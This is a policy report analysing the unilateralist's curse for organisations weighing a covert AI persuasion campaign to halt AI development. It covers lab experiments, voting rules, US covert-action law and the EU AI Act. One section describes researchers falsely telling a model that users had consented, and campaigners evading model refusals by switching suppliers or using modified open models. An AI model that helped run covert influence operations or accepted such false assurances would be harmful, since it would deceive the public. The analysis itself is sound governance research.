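This result may not show that people can allow for the curse privately, because the participants may have had other motives. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, point out that some people may vote to convict because they do not want to be the one who lets the defendant go free. The same problem would arise with persuasion campaigns, since an organisation that holds back because it fears the responsibility looks the same as one that has allowed for the curse.

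Esponda and Vespa designed an experiment to separate sound reasoning from such motives. A jar held ten balls, and participants knew how many were red and how many were blue. The experimenters selected one ball at random, and each participant voted on its colour together with two computers. The participant earned $2 if the majority was correct. The computers' votes depended on the ball's colour. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability that the participant knew, and otherwise voted red.

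The right answer is always to vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. If the selected ball is red, the computers will outvote the participants, so their vote can matter only if the ball is blue. Participants knew exactly how the computers behaved and needed no difficult arithmetic. Even so, 79% of those who received no feedback failed to vote this way consistently, and so did half of those who learned the result after each of 45 rounds.

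Hints made little difference. Of 76 participants who had not grasped the point, one did so after a first leading question and five after a second. A full written explanation worked better, raising the share who voted correctly from 28% to 57% among those without feedback and from 52% to 62% among those with it. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), likewise reports that 50% to 80% of participants made mistakes, depending on feedback.

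A separate group of 58 participants could see the computers' votes before casting their own and did far better, with 78% drawing the right conclusion. But after 93 rounds of practice, when the same people had to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, only 21% gave the right advice. They could learn from what others had done but found it hard to learn from what others would have done in an imagined case. One reason may be that people perceive hypothetical signals as less informative. Aina and colleagues report this in a later version of *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023), which compared how people respond to information they have received and to information they only imagine receiving.

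The tenth organisation would therefore probably take nine actual refusals more seriously than nine imagined ones, even if both should carry the same weight. If the ten organisations made errors at the rates seen in the laboratory, five to eight of them would act on any positive estimate and the rest would use the threshold of 1.5. A campaign at V* = −1 would then go ahead between 59% and 75% of the time. The comparison is crude, since an organisation can take advice and deliberate for months, but it shows that much of the benefit depends on nearly everyone understanding the argument.

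### Lessons from auctions

Laboratory bidders often make the same mistake. Esponda and Vespa cite several auction experiments by Kagel, Levin and their colleagues in which people bid too much for an object worth the same to everyone. They also describe an experiment by Charness and Levin in which half the cards were worth 20 and half were worth 119. Participants made an offer for a random card. If the offer was at least the card's value, they paid it and received one and a half times the card's value. An offer of 20 buys only the low-value cards and earns 10 each time. An offer of 119 always succeeds, but it earns 59.5 on a high-value card and loses 89 on a low-value one, so it loses money on average. About half of the participants chose the high offer.

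Charness and Levin's participants had no rivals, so their mistake can't have come from misjudging other people. Neglecting the winner's curse doesn't fully explain it either. Someone who overlooked what a successful offer implies would think that an offer of 20 might buy a card of average value, which would make the low offer look even better than it is. Some people seem to struggle with such problems for other reasons too, so explaining the curse to them might not be enough.

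Oil companies did much better. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied American auctions of offshore drilling rights between 1954 and 1970. Companies could survey the seabed but not drill before bidding, and they often interpreted similar surveys very differently. Hendricks and colleagues compared the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. Companies bid less than they expected a tract to be worth, and they bid less aggressively on tracts with more than six potential bidders, as they should to avoid the winner's curse. The data ruled out a model in which companies ignored what winning implied about a tract's value. However, on tracts with six or fewer potential bidders, companies tended to overestimate the value and bid too much.

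The comparison with campaigns works only if each tract was worth about the same to every bidder. A later study, *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in U.S. Offshore Oil Lease*, finds evidence of such a common value in these auctions. It also finds that ignoring unrecorded differences between tracts makes that evidence harder to see.

The companies had chances to learn that the ten organisations would lack. The government auctioned hundreds of tracts, the winners drilled, and a company that had bid too much found out. Feedback also helped in Esponda and Vespa's experiment. By the fortieth round, 47% of the participants who received it were voting correctly, compared with 19% of those who did not. An organisation considering a secret campaign to prevent an AI catastrophe might face the decision only once, and if it held back, it would never learn what the campaign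 would have achieved.

### What an actor would need to know

An organisation could leave the arithmetic to an AI, but it would still have to supply the numbers. The number of capable actors is the hardest to find. Even the oil companies, which employed scouts to watch their rivals' surveys, did not know who would bid on which tract. To conceal their real interests, some surveyed tracts they had already rejected. Organisations considering covert campaigns would have at least as much reason to hide their plans.

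Underestimating the number of organisations lets more harmful campaigns go ahead, and overestimating it stops more good ones. Suppose there are ten organisations but each believes there are only two, and so uses a threshold of 0.54. The harmful campaign at V* = −1 then goes ahead 47% of the time, compared with 6% if they had counted correctly. If there are two and each allows for ten, a good campaign at V* = +1 goes ahead only 52% of the time, compared with 90% at the right threshold.

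The actor also needs to know how independent everyone's errors are. If all ten organisations made exactly the same error, the tenth would learn nothing from the other nine's refusals, and the right threshold would be zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the best threshold for ten is about 1.1, compared with 1.5 for independent errors. People who have read the same essays about AI should therefore make a smaller allowance for one another's refusals. But this shouldn't make them confident, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

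Accuracy is no easier to judge, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting the effects of secret campaigns to halt AI development. An organisation therefore can't tell whether its favourable impressions are right 75% of the time or 55%. If they are right 55% of the time, it should act on a favourable impression only if its action threshold is below 0.55, whatever it believes about the others.

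Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in their working paper that real actors will probably have different starting assumptions and overlapping information, and won't know how many others there are. They say a more complex calculation could allow for all of this. But it would rest on guesses about each of these things, and an organisation that wanted to run the campaign could easily choose guesses that permitted it.

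The argument also depends on a second campaign changing nothing, which is why an actor can ignore the possibility that someone else will act. This is not true of secret campaigns if each additional one brings its own risk of exposure. An organisation would then have to consider what its campaign would add to any already running, and if those were well hidden, it could not tell whether the other nine had declined or had already started.

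## Do consultation and deference correct the error?

An organisation could avoid much of the guesswork about what the other nine think by asking them. Suppose for now that all ten can talk freely without risk of exposing the campaign. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for unilateralist situations, under which anyone acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, or to spoil a joint undertaking alone, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same.

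The principle sets a goal but doesn't specify how to reach it. Actors can exercise caution privately. Those who can communicate may also try to reach a shared opinion, or they can keep their separate opinions and let the group decide what to do.

### Talking it over

In consultation, the organisations share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. One may know about the field experiment on stealth persuasion, while another still relies on earlier, more encouraging studies.

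If the ten organisations pooled their estimates completely, they would almost never run a harmful campaign, as long as their errors were independent. Real discussions rarely pool estimates completely. Suppose each organisation moves its estimate halfway to the group's average and then acts on its own judgement. Using the basic model, we calculate for this report that a campaign at V* = −1 would go ahead about 28% of the time. That is about a third of the 82% without consultation, but still more than the 16% risk if only one organisation were deciding.

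Consultation also takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sharing information is sometimes dangerous too, because an organisation that explained in detail why its campaign would work might teach nine others how to run one.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that society often pools opinions without anyone thinking about the curse. For instance, countries exchange information and estimates when they negotiate over pollution. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, and gives the example of future AI, a new and under-regulated technology with a small chance of extreme harm.

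### Why discussion may not end in agreement

A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 seems to imply that discussion will succeed. It concerns two perfectly rational people who have the same prior beliefs, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, and who then see different evidence. If each knows the other's new probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither person reveals their evidence.

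Consultation works because a rational person's opinion is evidence. Suppose one organisation thinks a campaign is 80% likely to do good, and another, equally careful, puts it at 30%. The second has probably seen something discouraging, so the first should lower its figure. From the size of that change, the second can infer something about the strength of the first's evidence, and it adjusts its own figure in turn. They have no reason to stop until their figures match.

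Suppose the tenth organisation's estimate is +0.5, the other nine estimates average −1, and all ten are equally reliable with independent errors. Bostrom and colleagues would take the plain average, −0.85, as the best joint estimate, and all ten organisations should accept that the campaign would probably do harm.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to most real disagreements. Two organisations may start with different views of how governments respond to public pressure, and then no amount of shared evidence is guaranteed to make them agree. It is also hard for people to learn each other's honest probability estimates, particularly if some of them exaggerate to win the argument.

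The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to resolve a similar disagreement among 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The experts spent a median of 31 hours reading and talking with people who held the opposite view, and the forecasters spent a median of 80. Neither side moved substantially towards the other. The ten organisations all want a halt, so they have more in common than these two groups did, but they could easily still disagree about a campaign after a long discussion.

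### "Comply in action, defy in thought"

Bostrom and colleagues use this slogan for moral deference, in which an actor keeps its own opinion but defers to the group on whether to act. The tenth organisation could still believe that the other nine are wrong, and tell them so, without acting on that belief.

Bostrom and colleagues compare moral deference to Joseph Raz's justification for the authority of law. On Raz's view, someone should accept an authority if following its directives would make them better at doing what they already have reason to do. By this reasoning, an organisation that wrongly approves a harmful campaign 16% of the time should obey a vote that would wrongly approve it 0.2% of the time, even when the organisation believes its campaign would do good.

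The simplest form of deference requires no discussion of the campaign. Under the "tallest decides" rule, the tallest person able to act goes ahead if they think the value is above zero, and everyone else holds back. Height is unrelated to judgement, so the decision no longer falls to whoever made the most favourable error. If the ten organisations let the oldest of them decide, the risk at V* = −1 would fall from 82% to 16%. However, this would leave nine opinions unused and offer no protection if the oldest organisation is biased. Bostrom and colleagues also think people would be very unlikely to accept such a rule.

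They are more hopeful about a majority vote among those able to act. In a graph of six strategies for five actors, the vote's payoff is close to that of someone who always knows the true value. The figures below are an original calculation from the same assumptions. The last column gives the average benefit per campaign considered when true values follow the standard bell curve.

| How five actors decide | A harmful campaign (V* = −1) goes ahead | A good campaign (V* = +1) goes ahead | Average benefit |
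|---|---|---|---|
| Any one acts on its own estimate | 58% | nearly 100% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.35 |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.36 |
| Someone who knows the true value | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Averaging does slightly better than voting because it takes account of how strongly each actor feels, but this also makes it easier to manipulate. If nine organisations report −1 and the tenth claims +10, the average is +0.1 and the campaign goes ahead. A vote would reject it by nine to one. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) warns of a similar problem when people with more at stake get more voting weight, since they gain by exaggerating their stake. Voting yields only 0.01 units less benefit than averaging, which seems worth accepting to avoid this problem. Having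 the organisations write down their opinions before discussing them would also help, because one persuasive speaker could not then give everyone the same error.

People have sometimes deferred to a group in practice. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, which led to guidelines for resuming the work. This is encouraging, but a biologist who broke the pause would probably have had to publish to benefit from it, whereas a covert campaigner would want to keep the campaign secret.

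### How many votes should it take?

The ten organisations could require any number of approvals from one to ten. With independent errors, the choice has these effects:

| Approvals required | A harmful campaign (V* = −1) goes ahead | A good campaign (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 49% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 80% |
| 10 | practically never | 18% |

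Requiring unanimity removes the unilateralist's curse but lets any one organisation block a good campaign, just as any of them could sink the joint public warning by refusing to sign. A vote of six to four avoids both problems. *The Axiom of Consent* acknowledges that unanimity can let holdouts paralyse a group, but insists that any lower requirement binds some people without their authorisation and that nobody should call this consent.

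A harmful campaign might do much more damage than a good one would do good, which seems to call for more than a simple majority. Whether it does depends on how accurate the voters are. In the yes-or-no version of the problem, where good and bad campaigns are equally likely and each impression is right with probability r, every approval multiplies the odds that the campaign is good by r / (1 − r). Every refusal divides the odds by the same amount. If approvals outnumber refusals by m, the campaign is worth running when

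(r / (1 − r))^m > q / (1 − q)

where q is the action threshold, the probability of success needed to justify the campaign.

Suppose the possible harm is three times the possible benefit, so q is 0.75. If each organisation is right 84% of the time, a vote of six to four makes the campaign 97% likely to be good, and a simple majority is enough. If each is right only 60% of the time, it takes seven votes, and at 55% it takes eight. Nobody knows how accurately organisations can judge secret campaigns, so a cautious group would have good reason to require more than six votes. If the organisations' errors were correlated, the votes would be weaker evidence and the requirement should be higher still.

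### When people want different things

So far the organisations have wanted the same result and disagreed about whether a campaign would achieve it. The reason for requiring a supermajority is different when people want different results. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studied this problem using solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost only about $8 billion a year, so a country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. The country that wanted the most cooling, which Weitzman calls the "free driver", would then set the temperature for everyone.

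In Weitzman's model, each person has a preferred amount of cooling. They lose λ for every unit above it and 1 − λ for every unit below it. At any given level, let F be the share of people who already have as much cooling as they want, or more. A little more cooling costs these people λF in total and benefits the rest by (1 − λ)(1 − F). The benefit is larger exactly when

1 − F > λ

The increase is worthwhile when the share of people who want more is greater than λ. If increases require that share of the vote and reductions require 1 − λ, voting leads to the level that minimises total loss. Weitzman suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. This makes λ 0.75, so an increase would need three quarters of the votes and a reduction would need a quarter.

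The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the ten organisations represented equal groups of people with different interests, and those harmed by a campaign would each lose three times what each of the others gained. Approval should then take eight votes out of ten, because the outvoted groups really would lose. If the organisations disagreed only about the facts and were each right 84% of the time, six votes would be enough, because six approvals would be evidence that the other four organisations were mistaken.

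Real disagreements about covert persuasion would probably involve both facts and values. Organisations might disagree about how long a change in opinion lasts and about how bad it is to deceive voters. They would need to separate these questions before choosing a sensible voting rule.

Weitzman's result depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone has the same λ and that losses grow linearly. He also admits that he has no good answer to why countries would agree to be bound by such votes.

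*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested the free-driver problem in a laboratory, but not the voting rule. Students in Bologna played in groups of six two-person teams. Each team could add up to 15 units to a shared total, at a cost of 4 per unit. Two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10, and each team lost 10 for every unit by which the total missed its target. The best total for the group was 6. The average total was 9.8, almost the 10 that the teams with the highest target wanted, and the groups earned 82% of what they could have earned.

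In another version, teams could also subtract units. The average total fell to 5.97, but the groups earned only 34% of the possible amount, because teams spent money cancelling one another's efforts and the total was often far from 6. This suggests that secret counter-campaigns by the other nine organisations would be a poor substitute for a vote.

In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 192 students in groups of three. They also found too much geoengineering in every version, but the keenest players generally contributed less than the theory predicted, and the others contributed a little when they should have contributed nothing. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) let teams pay one another to hold back. In theory, these payments could have produced the best total, but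 they helped only modestly. Many offers were not in both sides' interests, and teams did not take up some that were.

These experiments are about conflicting preferences and do not test the unilateralist's curse directly. Each team knew exactly what every outcome was worth to it, so no team could overestimate the benefit. Payments would also do little to correct a factual error. If the tenth organisation believed that its campaign would prevent human extinction, the other nine could hardly offer it enough to stop.

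### If all ten share a mistaken premise

Suppose all ten organisations trust an essay that overstates how long changes in public opinion last. A campaign at V* = −1 then looks about 1.4 units better to them than it is. If half the variance of their errors is shared, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, each organisation has a 72% chance of approving the campaign.

If any organisation may act alone, the campaign is almost certain to go ahead. It goes ahead 72% of the time if the oldest organisation decides, and 88% of the time under a majority vote. Majority voting does worse here because it cancels the individual errors that might have led a single organisation to refuse by luck. Requiring eight votes cuts the risk to 44%, compared with 0.001% under the same rule when errors are independent.

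Consultation can help if someone brings evidence the others lack. An organisation that knew how far the AI's effect had faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could challenge the essay's claim. If all ten organisations believed the claim, a vote among them would not correct the mistake. The ten should therefore seek out people who doubt their shared assumptions, whether or not those people also get a vote.

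### If one organisation refuses to be bound

Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to obey a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let that nation help restrict the others when it will not accept the same restriction. Excluding it from the vote might also encourage nations to abide by the result.

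However, exclusion would not stop the tenth organisation. If nine organisations obey a majority vote and the tenth acts on its own estimate, a campaign at V* = −1 goes ahead 16% of the time, compared with 0.2% if all ten obey. Deference by the nine still reduces the risk, which would be 82% if nobody deferred. If three organisations refuse to be bound, the risk is about 40%.

Even without a vote, the nine should tell the tenth what they think. Suppose again that its estimate is +0.5 and theirs average −1. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is positive only if the tenth's opinion deserves more than 18 times the weight of each of the others, which requires its typical error to be less than a quarter of theirs. An organisation that goes ahead after nine honest refusals is therefore claiming that its judgement is much more accurate than each of the others', unless it has good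 reason to think that the nine share the same mistake.

The nine organisations can't punish the tenth for defying them in the ways that states can punish each other. Climate Strategies' *Solar geoengineering governance and parametric insurance* argues that a country attempting geoengineering against the objections of key states would probably fail, because those states could respond with sanctions, diplomatic isolation or cyberattacks. The nine could threaten to expose the tenth's campaign, but exposure might discredit honest warnings about AI, which is one of the harms they want to prevent. The tenth might therefore reasonably doubt that they would carry out the threat.

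## Who could authorise a campaign on behalf of others?

A majority vote among the ten organisations would remove most of the risk that one of them runs a harmful campaign by mistake. But the organisations would be deciding whether to deceive millions of people who have no vote, and they would have votes only because they own persuasive AI systems. A campaign may therefore need collective authorisation, meaning prior permission from a body entitled to decide for others.

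### Who should get a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could each launch an initiative that would affect millions of people. The three would approve it by two votes to one, but almost everyone else affected thinks it would do more harm than good. It might then be morally better to let everyone affected vote. For a covert campaign to halt AI development, the voters would include the campaign's audience and probably people in other countries, since a halt would affect them too.

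The audience has a special claim to a vote on the deception. People could want a halt and still refuse to be tricked into supporting one, and no organisation knows better than they do whether they would mind. They may be worse judges of whether the campaign would work. Condorcet's theorem implies that if voters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. With 1,001 independent voters, the majority is right 99.9% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but less than 0.1% of the time if each is right only 45% of the time.

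Bostrom and colleagues also mention the option of giving a vote to everyone competent enough to evaluate the initiative, but someone would have to define competence. If the ten organisations defined it as familiarity with the arguments about AI risk, they would mostly admit people who had read the same essays and made the same errors.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that restricting the vote to capable actors can also skew it towards those who liked the idea from the start. Some organisations may be unable to run a campaign only because they considered the idea years ago, judged it harmful and never built the means.

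An original calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 63 organisations considered building a persuasive AI for a campaign with V* = −1, and each built it only if it thought the campaign worthwhile. On average, ten would have built it. Those ten now reconsider the campaign. Each organisation's new error has a correlation of 0.5 with its old one but is independent of the other organisations' errors. Each of the ten has a 39% chance of approving the campaign, compared with 16% for an organisation not selected in this way. A majority of the ten approves it about 16% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ten unselected organisations. If the other 53 could vote as well, a majority would practically never approve it.

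The bias would be smaller if most organisations had acquired persuasive AI as a by-product of general research, because owning it would be weak evidence of what they think of secret campaigns. The bias would be larger for tools that only an enthusiast for such campaigns would build, such as a ready-made network of false accounts.

There is also an argument for shrinking the electorate by excluding any actor that refuses to be bound by the result, like the fifth nation in the geoengineering example. This rule would be hard to apply to covert persuasion, because an organisation could promise to respect the vote, lose it, and run the campaign anyway without anyone noticing. If an openly defiant organisation were excluded, the others would also lose its evidence unless they still let it make its case.

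Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open. They do see one practical advantage in polling exactly those who could act, since this group is often easy to identify. That may be true of nations capable of geoengineering, but nobody has a list of the organisations that could run a covert AI persuasion campaign.

A real vote of everyone affected would also reveal the campaign to its audience. If the public cannot decide directly, an existing institution would have to decide on its behalf.

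### What an American president can authorise

Governments already run secret influence campaigns, and an elected government can claim to act for its citizens. The main American rules are in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The latest amendment in the copy certified by the Government Publishing Office in April 2026 is from December 2023.

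The section defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government does not intend its role to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. A government's secret campaign to make a foreign parliament vote for a halt would fit this definition. The Congressional Research Service (2019) explains that the same rules apply when an agency uses cyber capabilities in a covert action.

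The president must first issue a finding, which is a determination that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing, except in an emergency, when officials must record the decision at once and write the finding within 48 hours. It must name every agency that will take a significant part and state whether outsiders, such as a private company, will do so. A finding cannot approve past action, except in such an emergency, and it cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any American statute. No agency may spend money on the action until the president has issued the finding.

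The president must then inform Congress, in one of three ways:

| Type of notice | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The intelligence committees of both chambers | Before the action starts |
| Limited | Eight congressional leaders, and any others in the leadership whom the president adds | Before the action starts |
| Delayed | The intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion", with reasons for the delay |

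The eight leaders are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee. The president may limit notice to them only in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, and must explain why in writing. The other committee members still learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give them access or justify the restriction again.

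None of these people can veto the action. Under a related section of the U.S. Code, nothing in these rules requires the committees' approval before the action starts. Members can object and warn the president, and Congress can refuse to fund an activity, but the president may go ahead over their objections.

The protection from notifying the eight leaders therefore depends on whether the president listens to them. A president who weighted all nine estimates equally would be much less likely to approve a harmful campaign, though the benefit would be smaller if all nine people had read the same intelligence briefing.

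The procedure allows the details to be kept to a handful of people. Congress also requires the president to have a written plan for responding to leaks about each type of activity in a covert action, so it evidently did not assume that secrecy would last.

The US legal definition of covert action excludes traditional diplomatic and military activities, so the government would not need a presidential finding for a campaign about AI that it classified as traditional military activity. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign went ahead under an order from the defense secretary, after diplomats had objected.

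The other limit is a ban on any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". A president who feared an AI catastrophe could not use this law to secretly persuade American voters or members of Congress. Their support for a halt would probably matter most, since OpenAI, Google and other leading developers are American. The ban depends on intention, so it would not obviously cover a campaign aimed at foreigners that Americans also happened to read.

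There is a good democratic reason for this ban. A president can act for Americans because they vote, and secretly steering their opinions would undermine the source of that authority. But the law allows a president to deceive foreigners, who did not elect the president and have no representatives on the committees. American voters can authorise their government to take risks on their behalf, but it is much less clear that they can consent on behalf of, say, Canadians to a campaign that deceives them.

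Section 3093 covers only the government's own activities. It neither permits nor forbids a private organisation's independent campaign, so the tenth organisation could not obtain a finding for its project unless the government adopted it.

### What European law already settles

The European Union's AI Act applies to private organisations as well as public ones. It contains a ban on harmful manipulation and several duties to disclose the use of AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left the start date of the manipulation ban unchanged but gave older systems extra time to meet one of the disclosure duties:

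| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Systems must tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Users of AI must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

The ban applies only if four conditions all hold, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in non-binding guidelines. First, someone must supply or use an AI system. Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, the techniques must aim to impair, or actually impair, people's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Fourth, the result must cause significant harm or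 be reasonably likely to.

An organiser with good intentions can still break the ban, because it does not require intent to harm. The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, in which people know that someone is trying to influence them and the system's objectives are open. A campaign that hid its purpose would not fit that description. It could still escape the ban, because the Commission mainly considers physical, psychological and financial harms. The Commission says broader harm to society may add to these, but does not say whether a distorted vote would be enough by itself. It also says that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

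The disclosure duties apply without proof of harm, but they mostly cover only one of the three things a campaign can hide, which is its use of AI. Draft guidelines described by the law firm William Fry include social media bots among the systems that must identify themselves as AI, so automated accounts posing as ordinary citizens would probably break the rules. An AI tutor that disclosed it was a machine would comply even if it secretly steered users towards a halt. A letter to a minister that an AI wrote and a real supporter signed would probably need no label, because it wasn't published to inform the public. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, notes that even published text can be exempt from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

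The Act therefore mainly exposes the use of AI. If AI labels do little to reduce persuasion, this is the secret an organiser could most easily give up. Separate EU rules require advertisers to disclose political advertisements and explain how they target people, which may reveal more about a campaign's purpose.

The duties also apply to American companies if their AI's output reaches people in the EU, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the accompanying guidelines will apply only after they are formally adopted in all EU languages. The duties do not depend on the guidelines' adoption.

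The ban has no procedure for permitting harmful manipulation in a good cause. An AI company that used its own model for a campaign would in most cases come under the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The office can inspect a company's premises. It must also publish any decision that a company has broken the rules, including the company's name, so a company could not rely on it to keep a campaign secret.

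However, the Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who does the work, so it can cover a private company hired by a state. The EU's highest court leaves each member state to define its essential security interests, although a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking them. A government that regarded uncontrolled AI as a threat to the state could argue that a secret campaign was a matter of national security. The AI Act would then leave the decision to that government and its national law.

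### Can a supplier or its model refuse?

An organisation without its own AI model has to use someone else's, which gives the supplier a chance to object. OpenAI, for example, closes the accounts of covert influence operations it discovers. The European Commission expects suppliers to build in safeguards against manipulation prohibited by the AI Act, forbid such uses in their terms and respond when they learn of misuse. It expects customers not to bypass the safeguards. But it says suppliers should not monitor everything their customers do, so some misuse will go unseen.

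A flat rule against covert influence has an advantage over case-by-case judgement because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of V*. A customer cannot get an exception by presenting an overoptimistic forecast. The rule would also block a campaign that really would prevent a catastrophe, and anyone who wants suppliers to enforce it has to accept that.

A model that applies such a rule has to rely largely on what its user tells it. The Zurich researchers falsely told one model that the Reddit users had consented, whereas participants in the eight-week study of stealth persuasion had agreed to take part in research. The two situations could look much the same to a model that sees only the conversation.

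Even a perfectly reliable refusal would stop a campaign only if the organiser had no alternative. When an operation needed an American embassy's consent, one refusal could end it. An organiser refused by one AI supplier can ask another, so the campaign stops only if every supplier refuses. If ten models each refused 90% of such requests, independently of one another, there would be a 65% chance that at least one agreed. A modified open model that never refused would raise this to 100%, and some state-backed groups and private firms already run their operations on open models. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to its rules on manipulation and disclosure, but the company that released a model cannot see what people do with their own copies.

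Suppliers could make their refusals more effective by acting together. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a group of scientific journals responded in the early 2000s to two published studies that some people thought could help to develop biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice before publishing it. The agreement had no legal force, but it made a dangerous paper less likely to appear just because one editor was unusually relaxed about the risk. AI companies could similarly agree on how to handle requests for covert persuasion, though the agreement would have little effect unless the makers of open models joined.

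An AI company would be poorly placed to authorise its own campaign. It answers mainly to its owners and has no mandate from the public. A halt that closed its competitors might benefit it, so its estimate of the campaign's value would be hard to trust. Its rules for customers would restrain it only if someone inside the company had the power to enforce them against its leaders. The campaign would stay secret only as long as every employee who knew about it stayed silent.

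### The most permissive authority decides

If each organisation promises to follow the law of its own country, the decision can shift from the most optimistic organisation to the most optimistic government. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this can create a new unilateralist situation between nations, because the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

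Better procedures within each country reduce the problem but do not remove it. The next table is this report's own extension of the basic model. It gives the probability that at least one state authorises a campaign at V* = −1, assuming that everyone's errors are independent and that every state has some organisation that would use the permission.

| Number of states | One leader decides in each | A five-member body votes in each |
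|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 58% | 15% |
| 10 | 82% | 27% |
| 27 | 99% | 57% |

Each of the 27 EU member states can make its own case for the national security exclusion. With that many authorities, the harmful campaign is more likely than not to go ahead, even if each one holds a careful vote. If the same 135 people voted together, they would almost never approve it. Correlated errors would reduce the risk, as they do among organisations, but allies who share intelligence could then all make the same mistake.

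The table may be too optimistic, because it assumes that every state considers the question. A state with no law on covert persuasion allows every campaign without judging any, and an organisation that can operate from anywhere may choose to operate from such a state. States also have different interests. One with no AI industry would lose little from a halt and might approve a campaign that would badly damage another country's economy.

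Even if every country copied the American ban on covert influence at home, the problem would remain, because each public would be protected only from its own government's covert operatives. A stricter rule would require the consent of the country where the audience lives. Each audience would then have one authority, and if that authority were a five-member body like those in the table, the risk for that audience would be at most 3%. But the organisers of a campaign to change the minds of a country's leaders could hardly ask those leaders for permission, and if the audience was the voters, their own government would have to agree to let someone deceive them.

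## What if no one can be asked without giving the campaign away?

Consultation, voting and authorisation all mean telling somebody about the campaign, and a covert campaign can fail as soon as the wrong person hears of it. The tenth organisation ought to ask others first because it can start the campaign alone, but anyone it asks could tell a journalist, an opponent or the audience, and so spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues give a harmless example. A sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and most of the players want to keep the secret, but one thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach, and does.

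### How many people is it worth asking?

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose each person consulted has an independent 5% chance of leaking the plan, and each judge, the asker included, is right about a campaign 75% of the time. The group decides by majority vote. Good and bad campaigns are equally common, with a good one worth +1 unit and a bad one −1. A leak stops the campaign whichever way the vote goes, and it may also do damage of its own, for instance by discrediting honest warnings about AI. The average value per campaign considered is then

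½ × s × (2A − 1) − (1 − s) × c

where A is the probability that the majority is right, s is the probability that the plan stays secret, and c is the damage from a leak.

| Others asked | Majority is right | Plan stays secret | Average value if a leak does no damage | Average value if a leak does 1 unit of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 84% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
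| 4 | 90% | 81% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 98% | 49% | 0.24 | −0.28 |

If a leak does nothing worse than stop the campaign, asking four people is best, and asking fourteen is slightly worse than asking nobody. If a leak does as much damage as a bad campaign, asking nobody is best. The answer also depends on how likely each person is to leak. At 1%, asking fourteen would be worth 0.42 units if leaks did no damage. At 15%, even asking two would not be worthwhile.

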